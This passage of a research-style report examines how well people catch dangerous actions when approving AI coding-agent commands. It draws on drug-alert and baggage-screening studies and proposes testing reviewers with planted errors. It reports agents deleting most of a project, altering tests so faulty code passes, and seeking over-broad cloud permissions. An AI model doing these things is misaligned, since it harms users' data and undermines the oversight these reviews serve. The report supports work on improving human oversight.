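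In 2006, Van der Sijs and colleagues saw no relationship between the number of alerts and the override rate, although override rates should rise with alert numbers if sheer volume drives overrides. They had only six studies to compare. Software at a teaching hospital in Amsterdam raised 36 alerts per 100 orders, and doctors overrode 90% of them. In primary care, the figures were 30 alerts and 55% in Montreal, and 14 alerts and 94% in Boston. Bryant and colleagues, whose work Ancker's team cites, also found no correlation between volume and override rate.

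These comparisons are weak evidence that volume is harmless. The hospitals used different software and counted different kinds of alert. In Bryant's study, doctors overrode 93% of all alerts, which left little room for the busiest doctors to override a larger share.

Miller and colleagues (2011) reviewed warfarin prescriptions and had experts identify the interaction alerts that doctors had wrongly overridden. As Ancker and colleagues describe the study, the only factor associated with wrong overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. The study was small and observational, but it measured mistakes, which most research on volume doesn't.

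### When an override takes a phone call

To override a warning about a contraindicated pair of drugs, doctors at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan must contact the hospital pharmacists for a password that changes daily, then enter it with a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) examined a year of these alerts in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*.

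The system logged 1,449 of these alerts, but many were repeats. Some doctors thought "cancel" would dismiss the alert, found that it had cancelled their order, and started again. Others cancelled deliberately, then reconsidered and re-entered the same drugs. The researchers counted each combination of doctor, patient and drug pair only once, which left 170 alerts. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 cases and obtained a password to override the alert in the other 111 (65.3%).

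Most of the doctors behind those 111 overrides knew about the interaction and wanted the drugs anyway. Alert fatigue can't explain the overrides, because the alerts were rare, at well under one per 1,000 prescriptions after repeats were removed, and each override required a conversation or at least a call. The most common pair, two types of cholesterol-lowering drug, accounted for 35 of the overrides.

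Nasuhara and colleagues found no record of harm from the overridden pairs in up to 28 months of notes. With no incidents in 111 cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 2.7%, and notes may not mention every reaction. The hospital also had no comparison group without passwords, so we can't tell how many careless overrides the phone call prevented. The recorded reasons don't help either, since nearly all the doctors chose "others".

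### Wrong rules and blind clicks

In *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010) studied how doctors go wrong by watching 18 trainee hospital doctors enter 35 orders for invented patients. The orders were designed to set off 13 alerts. The doctors worked in a noisy room under time pressure and believed they were testing how easy the software was to use. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to explain each decision.

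The fuller account in van der Sijs's thesis gives the counts. Of the 211 responses that the researchers could classify, 63 (30%) were wrong in the action, the reasoning or both. They sorted these errors by the kind of thinking behind them:

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or misapplied rule | 40 | Assuming that a stomach remedy can't interact with anything because the body doesn't absorb it |
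| Faulty reasoning about something unfamiliar | 15 | Accepting the maximum dose given in the alert, which was too high for the patient's condition |
| Automatic action without conscious attention | 8 | Dismissing an alert without noticing it |

The automatic errors, which most resemble a reflexive "allow", made up 13% of the errors but only about 4% of the responses. Ancker and colleagues quote them as "8 of 211 alerts (13%)", which pairs the number of these errors with the wrong total. One doctor made three of the eight. Three also involved the paroxetine warning, which replaced the carvedilol warning in the same window, so a doctor could easily think the first click hadn't registered. A clearer window might have prevented those three without reducing the number of alerts.

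About a quarter of the doctors showed signs of alert fatigue, such as saying they skipped interaction warnings. But the experiment can't show whether more alerts would have produced more errors, because all the doctors received the same alerts. The sample was also limited to 18 volunteers from one hospital, a fifth of those invited.

### What drives overrides

The most common reason for overriding an alert is that it is irrelevant. Doctors at Hokkaido overrode rare, conspicuous alerts because they disagreed with them. Doctors respond better to alerts they have reason to believe. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial that used only anticoagulant warnings reflecting clear medical consensus. Prescribers changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts, or 34%. Chou and colleagues describe a project that cut the override rate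 from 93.9% to 46.8% by fitting many alerts to the patient's circumstances and suppressing others.

Repetition is partly the same problem, since a repeated alert concerns a decision that the doctor has already made. Showing that repeats also make people less attentive to new alerts would require an experiment. The evidence on complexity is weaker. Acceptance fell as the number of reminders per visit rose, and wrong overrides of warfarin alerts were associated with clusters of trivial alerts, but neither study rules out other causes. The idea that alerts wear doctors down over time has the least support. The one clear decline occurred among doctors who had seen about five alerts each, and it could as easily have come from learning, including the probability matching described for hospital alarms.

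Learning from routine cases can also cause misses. The Rotterdam experiment included a warning about captopril, a blood-pressure drug, for an invented patient already taking the diuretic furosemide. Doctors routinely prescribe the two together, and the software warned about the pair regardless of which drug the patient started first. The danger arises when someone already on the diuretic starts captopril at a full dose, as this patient did, because their blood pressure can drop severely. Fifteen of the 18 doctors handled the alert wrongly, and several explained that the combination was standard. Yet all 18 dealt correctly with an order for a thousand times the intended dose of digoxin, a heart drug, and 15 of them corrected it before the alert appeared.

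A developer who has approved hundreds of harmless uploads to a code repository could make the same mistake with one that overwrites a colleague's work. Rest wouldn't help, because the developer would be applying a rule that had been right every time before. The approval prompt would have to show what makes this upload different.

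## People approving AI actions

The largest direct test of how well people review an AI agent's actions is Anthropic's August 2026 study of Claude Code. Anthropic published it when it announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) makes most of the decisions users previously made through approval prompts.

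### One dangerous command per tester

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

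The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They also missed most of the commands that the classifier missed.

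With so many testers, chance has little effect on the overall figure (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). The conditions of the study matter more. Developers might read more carefully at work, where they may lose their job for wiping a customer database, than testers do when they can only wipe a practice folder. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

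Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. In the same announcement, it promotes auto mode as a way to get more done, reporting that adopters on business plans produced about 25% more code changes. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes an Anthropic employee who told him the month before that the risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The employee may already have seen the data, but outsiders couldn't check it. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the count wrong, but it could have affected which commands went into the test. The announcement doesn't list them, so readers can't judge whether an ordinary developer would have found them clearly dangerous.

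The false-block rate is also missing, so we can't calculate the testers' discriminability. If they wrongly blocked 3% of harmless prompts, their d′ was about 0.8, far below the 2.49 of the fresh developer in the earlier example. If they blocked 13.6%, they did no better than chance.

In Yan's 113-person study, the people who reviewed every action blocked 60% of those that overreached, a much better result than Anthropic's testers had. But more than a third of the prompts in Yan's group were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad prompt in a whole session. The low-prevalence effect would produce a gap in that direction, although the tasks and the kinds of bad action also differed.

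### The drop after 50 prompts

Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout, which suggests the later commands weren't harder to recognise.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Suppose that four in five testers are careful and block 20% of dangerous commands however long they work, while the rest click quickly and block 5%. Both groups would see commands planted early, and together they would block 17% of them. If only the quick clickers reached 50 prompts, they alone would see commands planted late, and they would block 5%. The data would then show the reported drop even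 though nobody had become less careful.

A fairer comparison would take only testers who answered more than 50 prompts and compare those who saw the command early with those who saw it late. This would require the vendor to have randomized the command's position.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of the late group, but its other figures limit it. If no more than 17% of the remaining testers blocked the command, the late group can't have included more than about 28% of all testers, or roughly 300 people, because a larger group would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. With 300 people, the 5% would be fairly precise, with an interval from about 3% to 8%. With only 40 people, two of whom blocked the command, the interval would run from under 1% to 17%, and the drop could be due to chance.

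Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it explains only 4% of the misses. If every tester had blocked dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped 179 instead of 143, which is 36 of the 910 they missed. Testers missed most dangerous commands from the start, so rest or shorter sessions would not have prevented most of the misses.

The drop matters more to an employer whose reviewers regularly work long sessions. A review is worth the harm it prevents, and a reviewer who catches 5% of bad actions prevents less than a third as much harm as one who catches 17%, for the same hourly wage.

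The false-block rate would also help explain the drop. Suppose testers blocked 3% of harmless prompts early on. If that rate later fell to 0.5%, they could still tell dangerous commands from safe ones as well as before but had become more willing to approve. If it stayed at 3%, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, which is close to guessing.

It is harder to explain why the early rate was already so low. Rarity probably contributed, but people in the baggage-screening experiment still found 70% of targets when only one image in 100 had one. The testers may have been used to clicking "allow" in their own work, or seen no reason to protect code that wasn't theirs. Some may have read the command without understanding it. Even when the command came early, it may have followed a run of harmless prompts, which would have given the testers time to relax.

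### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic put the approval rate in Claude Code at 93% in March 2026. About five months later it was 97%, so the share of prompts that users reject had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become more careless, the model may have improved and proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users may have changed.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules cover a language interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off altogether.

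Nobody reviews actions taken where approval prompts are off, so those actions don't count towards the approval rate, and their catch rate is zero unless something else stops them. If a team's reviewers catch 60% of the bad actions they are asked about, but a quarter of bad actions happen where prompts are off, the team catches 45% of all bad actions.

Users treat plans very differently from commands. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. One explanation is that people scrutinise what they can judge. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A shell command may require technical knowledge they lack or depend on files they haven't seen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* supports part of this explanation. Of the approval formats it surveys, plans and line-by-line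 displays of file changes give people the most information, while the common one-line command gives them very little.

But users usually reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as wanting a different software library in a plan they otherwise like. Plans also arrive less often than commands, and sending one back before work starts wastes little effort. We therefore can't infer from the 39% how often users would notice a dangerous step in a plan, or use the gap between 39% and 3% to measure the benefit of clearer information.

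An experiment that keeps the evidence the same is a better test. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), some reviewers saw a full log of the agent's actions, while others saw the same evidence arranged around the pending action's consequences. The second group approved fewer unsafe actions, understood the situation better and decided faster. The sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals, but the result fits the idea that people miss dangers they would have to piece together themselves. Some dangers appear only when commands are combined. Exporting a customer list and sending a file to a contractor may each be fine, but together they can do something the user has forbidden.

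Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

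Unlike the paid testers, these users had something at stake. But they chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because they work on systems where mistakes are serious. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more often in auto mode, that mode's percentage falls without any gain in safety.

### Damage reports and developers' accounts

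*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these reports, 158 confirm harm, and the rest demonstrate an attack or point out a weakness.

The researchers judged that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Six reports fall into both groups. In one report, a user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

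The researchers conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything. That is plausible, but people may also turn prompts off because they trust the agent or want the work finished. The researchers' classification also has no category for someone who read a clear prompt, understood it and approved it anyway, so it can't show how often tired reviewers make that mistake. Public reports can't show what share of bad commands reviewers catch either, because a developer who blocks one has no problem to report.

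For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% reported reading them carefully, 34% reported skimming them and 21% reported approving by default. They could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

About 77% also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they don't expect. If Anthropic's testers did the same, they should have noticed a clearly dangerous command, yet 86% approved it. The testers may have cared less, but people also tend to overestimate their own diligence, and someone can read a command carefully without recognising the danger.

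The interviews suggest several reasons for approving too readily. One practitioner stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said he would read nothing and just test the result. Several pay less attention when the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do less damage. Paying less attention can be sensible when little is at stake, as it can be for a nurse to ignore a low-stakes alarm.

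Attention can also recover. One practitioner became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. He was presumably no less tired, so the stories must have made him think bad actions were more likely or more serious. These are recollections from volunteers, but they fit the evidence on nurses and alarms.

### Twice the review load and few reverts

One company doubled its reviewers' load. If overloaded reviewers let through more bad work, damage should have increased, but no such increase appeared in the company's records.

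*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared version.

By April 2026, each active developer produced about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the total had grown 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The way the company reviewed code changed too:

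| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages don't show that the amount of careful review increased. Of every 100 pull requests at the start, 39 received a written comment. For every 100 it handled then, the company later handled 310, and about 65 of those received a comment. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer commented on roughly as many pull requests as before but approved twice as many without comment. The total that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

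This looks more like a reviewer who can do a fixed amount of careful work than one who is wearing down. Someone who can properly review a few changes a month gives the rest a quick approval or leaves them to software. The average catch rate can then fall even though the reviewer is as alert and skilled as ever. Turan's simulated reviewer, by contrast, got worse with each item beyond a set capacity.

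The company's reviewers may have rationed their attention sensibly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyzed software projects that merge some changes without review, and found that they skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. The figures for changes written by people varied much less, from 8% to 14%. Projects seem to save their attention for changes that look risky. But skipping review of tests isn't always safe, as several of the file-damage reports describe agents that altered a test so that faulty code would pass it.

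*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in open-source AI research projects reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a typical gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor suitably, so a few prolific contributors may have skewed the average.

At the company, the thinner review did not visibly increase reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

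Reviewers did not simply approve AI-written code automatically. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. The paper describes the merge rate as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. Some of those may be drafts that developers abandoned, but others may be bad changes that reviewers stopped.

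A revert can show that a change broke something obvious soon after merging. It happens only if someone notices the problem, traces it to the change, and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. If the company had started merging many changes that crashed its product, reverts should have gone up.

Revert rates are much less sensitive to other kinds of harm. A security hole can sit in the code for years before anyone finds it. Developers often repair a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it. Code that works but is hard to maintain causes no revert either. When fewer people read the code, fewer can notice its faults, so reverts could stay low partly because review has become weaker.

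Even a reliable measure of defects wouldn't give the reviewers' catch rate. The number of bad changes that get through also depends on how many developers and agents write, and on how many the AI reviewers stop. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes are bad and human reviewers stop ten. If human reviewers then stop only four, but the AI reviewer stops six of the rest, ten still get through. The human catch rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the company sees no extra damage.

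That may be good enough for the company, and it is a reason not to assume that a higher load always costs money. But it applies less to approval prompts, because a command runs as soon as someone approves it, while a pull request usually goes through tests and can be undone later. Reverting a change doesn't make a leaked password secret again, and among the file-damage reports that include whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss.

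### Automation bias

Some of the testers' misses may come from automation bias rather than fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. An agent's proposed command is such a suggestion, so a reviewer with this bias would approve too readily from the first prompt. This could help explain why the early catch rate was only 17%.

Automation bias works the other way with drug alerts. The software warns against a decision the doctor has made, so the bias would make the doctor follow the warning too readily, as some did in the Rotterdam experiment when they accepted a maximum dose that was too high. Doctors who override nine alerts in ten are not deferring to the software most of the time, but that doesn't show whether developers defer to an agent that is usually right.

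Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem also grows over months and years. They begin with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to step in when the machine fails. A developer who no longer writes shell commands may slowly lose the ability to spot a dangerous one.

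Human approval of AI actions may create a feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether people approve of the results. A tired reviewer may approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If the company treats that approval as success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed proposals, which make careful review even less likely. Employers who judge reviewers by how quickly they clear their prompts also give them a reason to review less carefully.

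Mitchell and colleagues also dispute the claim that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent needs someone to authorise its actions, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

This answers the comparison with search engines, but not the general point about adaptation. Nurses seem to have learned which alarms mattered. To do the same, developers would need to find out which approvals were mistakes, and the prompts often contain too little information for them to learn from.

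*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new measurements. Its evidence for lost skill comes mostly from studies of other tasks, such as one that measured brain activity in people writing essays with AI, and from developers' accounts of their own boredom. The paper also cites Ancker's study of clinicians when it proposes tracking how acceptance changes with fatigue, although that study found little sign of a decline over time. The argument for long-term loss is reasonable, but testing it would require measuring the same developers' catch rates before and after months of working with agents.

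Automation bias is easier to test. Researchers could show two groups of reviewers the same commands, telling the first group that an agent wrote them and the second that an unfamiliar contractor did. If the second group blocked more commands, deference to the agent would explain part of the shortfall. If both groups blocked the same share, the cause would more likely be the format of the prompt, the rarity of bad commands or a lack of interest.

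### What carries over from other fields

Approval prompts share some features with each of the tasks in earlier sections, but not all of them with any one:

| Task | Does the person set the pace? | Base rate | Does it interrupt other work? | Feedback on mistakes | Information shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory watching | No, and the signal soon disappears | From about 1 in 150 to 1 in 5 | No, watching is the whole task | Usually none during the session | A simple sight or sound |
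| Breast screening | Yes | Under 1 in 100 | No, reading is the main task | Delayed, through audits and later diagnoses | The full image |
| Hospital alarms | Partly: nurses choose when to respond | From about 1 in 8 to 1 in 235 need action | Yes | Quick if the nurse checks the patient | The type of alarm, plus what the nurse knows about the patient |
| Drug alerts | Yes, the alert waits | At most 25% to 93% deserve a change | Yes, in the middle of an order | Rare and often delayed | The drugs and the risk, often without the patient's test results |
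| Approval prompts | Yes, but the agent usually waits too | Unknown at work; one per session in Anthropic's study | Yes | Often none unless damage appears | Often a single command |

The range for drug alerts comes from the five override studies compared earlier. The calculation adds the alerts that doctors accepted to those they wrongly overrode, and assumes that every acceptance was right.

The low-prevalence effect is the finding most likely to apply to people approving AI actions, because it appears in self-paced work and among trained professionals. A reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless commands for each bad one is also under pressure to answer, because the agent can't continue until they do.

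The decline in detection over a long watch applies less directly to approving AI actions, because prompts wait for an answer and a developer who writes code between them isn't watching continuously. Lapses of attention and a stricter criterion are still likely, but the loss may not be the same size. In Teichner's review, detection typically fell by 10 points from a fairly high starting level. Among Anthropic's testers, it fell by 12 points from only 17%, so something besides an ordinary vigilance decrement probably contributed.

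The small accuracy losses among mammogram readers shouldn't reassure an employer much. Those readers are accredited specialists whose job is to look for cancer, and a colleague checks every case. A developer answers approval prompts to get back to other work, usually with no second reviewer and no audit.

Hospital staff learn how often an alarm matters, and the same should hold for developers who answer approval prompts. But developers can pick out the urgent prompts, as nurses do with alarms, only if each prompt shows how its command differs from the others.

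Evidence from drug alerts suggests that people dismiss warnings mainly because they find them irrelevant, and the same could easily happen with approvals. However, the override rates and the low rate of harm after overrides cannot be used as estimates for AI actions, because doctors are defending their own orders and pharmacists often check those orders.

None of these fields gives the catch rate for a particular team. The catch rates measured directly on AI actions range from 13.6% among Anthropic's testers to 60% among Yan's participants. Neither figure comes from developers reviewing commands on their own projects, where a mistake would have consequences for them and a bad command might turn up once in 1,000 prompts.

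## Measuring how many bad actions reviewers catch

A team can measure its own catch rate by planting bad actions in the stream of approval prompts and counting how many the reviewers block. It needs these planted actions because an approval log shows what people decided, but not which actions were bad. The log's approval rates, override rates and response times can all change while the catch rate stays the same.

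Suppose reviewers block 80% of bad actions and 2% of good ones. If 5% of the agent's actions are bad, they approve 94.1% of all actions. If a better model cuts the share of bad actions to 1%, they approve 97.2%, so they seem to have become careless even though they are reviewing exactly as before. The approval rate can also barely change when reviewers do become careless. If one action in 1,000 is bad, reviewers who go from catching 80% of bad actions to none raise the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

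Override rates mislead in the same way, as the two drug-alert studies with matching override rates and very different shares of justified overrides showed.

Response times were not a reliable guide to accuracy in the airport study of sessions lasting up to an hour, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). As a session went on, screeners spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a manual search, even in the quieter sessions, where their detection stayed steady. A manager judging accuracy by response times in those sessions would have wrongly concluded that it was falling.

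### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used planted errors for more than 20 years, in a system called threat image projection. The software adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

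Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested how well this works at a European airport. They compared 728 screeners' catch rates on 1.2 million planted images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners whose catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

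But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted ones. The planted images were therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons they would catch.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images showed either a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that screeners detected weapons about 6.5 percentage points more often when the weapons lay at an odd angle to everything else in the image. Since one image in six had this flaw, removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

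The planted images also became less useful for telling screeners apart, because the average catch rate rose over four years until most screeners were near the top of the scale. Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

They measured this loss as a fall in reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison. By the last, it took 189. Decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test:

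new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the present reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many images, or about 360 in the first half-year. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day, of which 1% are planted, would need about 180 working days to see that many. The airport's figures won't transfer exactly, but a company should expect to measure a team's catch rate long before it can fairly rank the individuals.

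### Defining and building the planted errors

The test begins with a written definition of a bad action. A team could model its definition on the two scales, each from 0 to 10, that Anthropic used to grade real sessions. On the first, which measures harm, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The second measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. A team might define a bad action as one that scores at least 7 for harm and that the user did not explicitly request.

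Reviewers will still disagree about some cases. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes airport screeners who disagreed about whether to allow bowling balls and purses with handles shaped like brass knuckles. When Turan's three simulated reviewers labelled agent actions, their agreement measured 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

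Disagreement that large can more than halve a measured catch rate. The cautious simulated reviewer labelled 80 of the 125 actions as unsafe, and the pragmatic one labelled 38. Someone who blocked exactly those 38 would have a catch rate of 100% by the pragmatic reviewer's labels and at most 48% by the cautious reviewer's.

To avoid this, several people should label each candidate action independently, with the full context and plenty of time. Actions that they all consider bad can go into the main test. Contested actions are worth planting too, but the team should report them separately, because a reviewer who approves one may simply have a different tolerance for risk.

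The planted errors should also vary in difficulty, since a test made up only of obvious disasters says little about subtle ones. Real incidents are a good source. In one that Anthropic describes, an agent was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. A team could build three versions:

| Difficulty | Planted command | What the reviewer must notice |
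|---|---|---|
| Easy | Deletes the billing database | The command destroys data |
| Medium | Grants a role called "administrator" | The task needed only read access |
| Hard | Grants a role with a harmless name but full control | What the role permits |

The team can later check these guesses against the results. The airport researchers graded each weapon by how often screeners missed it over a year, using at least 29 responses for each. With only 29 responses, a miss rate can be off by 18 percentage points in either direction, which is accurate enough to separate easy items from hard ones but not to rank them finely.

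Each planted error should have a harmless twin that looks similar, such as a command that grants the correct read-only role. The team can use the twins to measure how often reviewers wrongly block good actions, which it needs to calculate d′. Riz à Porta and colleagues used this design. They prepared every image with and without the weapon, and no screener saw both versions. The rate of wrong rejections was unavailable at the airport with 1.2 million planted images because the software counted rejected bags, many of which contained real violations, such as large bottles of liquid.

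The overall catch rate depends on the mix of easy and hard errors. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. If 60% of the planted errors are easy, the measured catch rate is 66%. If only 20% of the real bad actions are easy, the team catches 42% of them. The team should report a catch rate for each level of difficulty, then weight those rates by its best estimate of the real mix.

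### Running the test

A computer should place the planted errors at random, for example by giving every prompt a 1% chance of being one. If the errors came at regular intervals, reviewers could relax after each one. Random placement over many sessions also lets the team compare each developer's early answers with that developer's late ones, so the difference can't come from careless developers working longer.

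Approving a planted error must do no harm. Anthropic's vendor changed only the text of the prompt. In a working system, that could let the agent run a real command that nobody has reviewed if the developer approves the planted text. It is safer to run nothing after a planted prompt, whatever the answer, and then show the real prompt. The agent also shouldn't receive the answer to the planted prompt, because it may change its plan after a refusal that had nothing to do with its own command.

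The software should record the decision, the response time and whether the reviewer opened any further details. It should also record how many prompts the reviewer had already answered that day, how long they had been working and when they last took a break. Some reviewers will do something other than approve or block, such as edit the command or ask a colleague. The simplest rule is to count a catch whenever the bad action would not have run.

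A reviewer who sees a planted command that leaks a password may start changing passwords across the company, so the software should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer answers. A short conversation later can establish why a reviewer missed an error. Some won't have read the prompt, some won't have understood it, and others will have understood it but thought it acceptable. At the airport in Buser's study, the quality team discussed each covert test with the screeners involved, then re-examined the X-ray image and reassessed how difficult the item had been.

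The team can then calculate the catch rate for successive parts of a session, such as prompts 1 to 50 and 51 to 100, and separately for light and heavy days. It should report the counts as well as the percentages. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. The team can fit a curve to the results later, if every part of the session has enough planted errors.

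### How many planted errors to use

The number depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. For two catch rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, each group needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

planted errors. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which statisticians call 80% power.

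For Anthropic's catch rates of 17% early and 5% late, the formula gives 106 planted errors in each group. The table compares planting errors with waiting for bad actions to occur naturally.

| Catch rates to tell apart | Bad actions per group | Prompts per group if 1% are planted errors | Prompts per group if 1 in 1,000 is naturally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% and 5% | 106 | 10,600 | 106,000 |
| 80% and 60% | 82 | 8,200 | 82,000 |
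| 80% and 70% | 294 | 29,400 | 294,000 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,094 | 109,400 | 1,094,000 |

At 200 prompts a day each, one developer would need 53 working days to get through 10,600 prompts, and a team of 20 would need less than three. Waiting for natural errors would take ten times as long, and someone would also have to check all 106,000 actions to find the bad ones.

The formula assumes that every answer is independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. In the 2023 airport study, differences between screeners accounted for about 10% of the variation in detection. If a company compares two separate groups of developers and plants ten errors for each person, it should multiply the sample size by about 1.9 (1 + 9 × 0.1), which raises it from 106 to about 200. Testing the same developers under both conditions largely avoids this increase.

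### How planting changes the catch rate

If 0.1% of an agent's actions are bad and the team plants errors in another 1% of prompts, 1.1% of what reviewers see is bad, eleven times the true rate. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the test may overstate how well reviewers normally do. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that changing how often threats appeared in a baggage-screening task shifted people's response criterion, which is how readily they report a threat.

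The bias could be large. If the fresh developer from the earlier examples wrongly blocks 5% of good actions during the test but only 1% normally, the test would show a catch rate of 80% when the usual rate is about 57%.

A team can compare how often reviewers block ordinary prompts before and after it starts planting errors. A rise suggests that the test has made them more suspicious. The team can also randomly assign developers to different rates of planted errors and see whether the catch rate is lower where planted errors are rarer. Lower rates take longer to test, because at one planted error in 400 prompts, a group needs 42,400 prompts to reach 106 planted errors.

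The bias from rarity disappears if the company keeps planting errors permanently, because reviewers then always work at the higher base rate. Airports do this to keep screeners alert as well as to measure them. The measured catch rate would still be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, and it would no longer apply if the planting stopped.

Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly assume a bag is safe when told that its image contains no planted threat. A developer who blocks a suspicious command and learns that it wasn't a test could make the same mistake and approve the command when the AI tries it again.

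### Changing the review load at random

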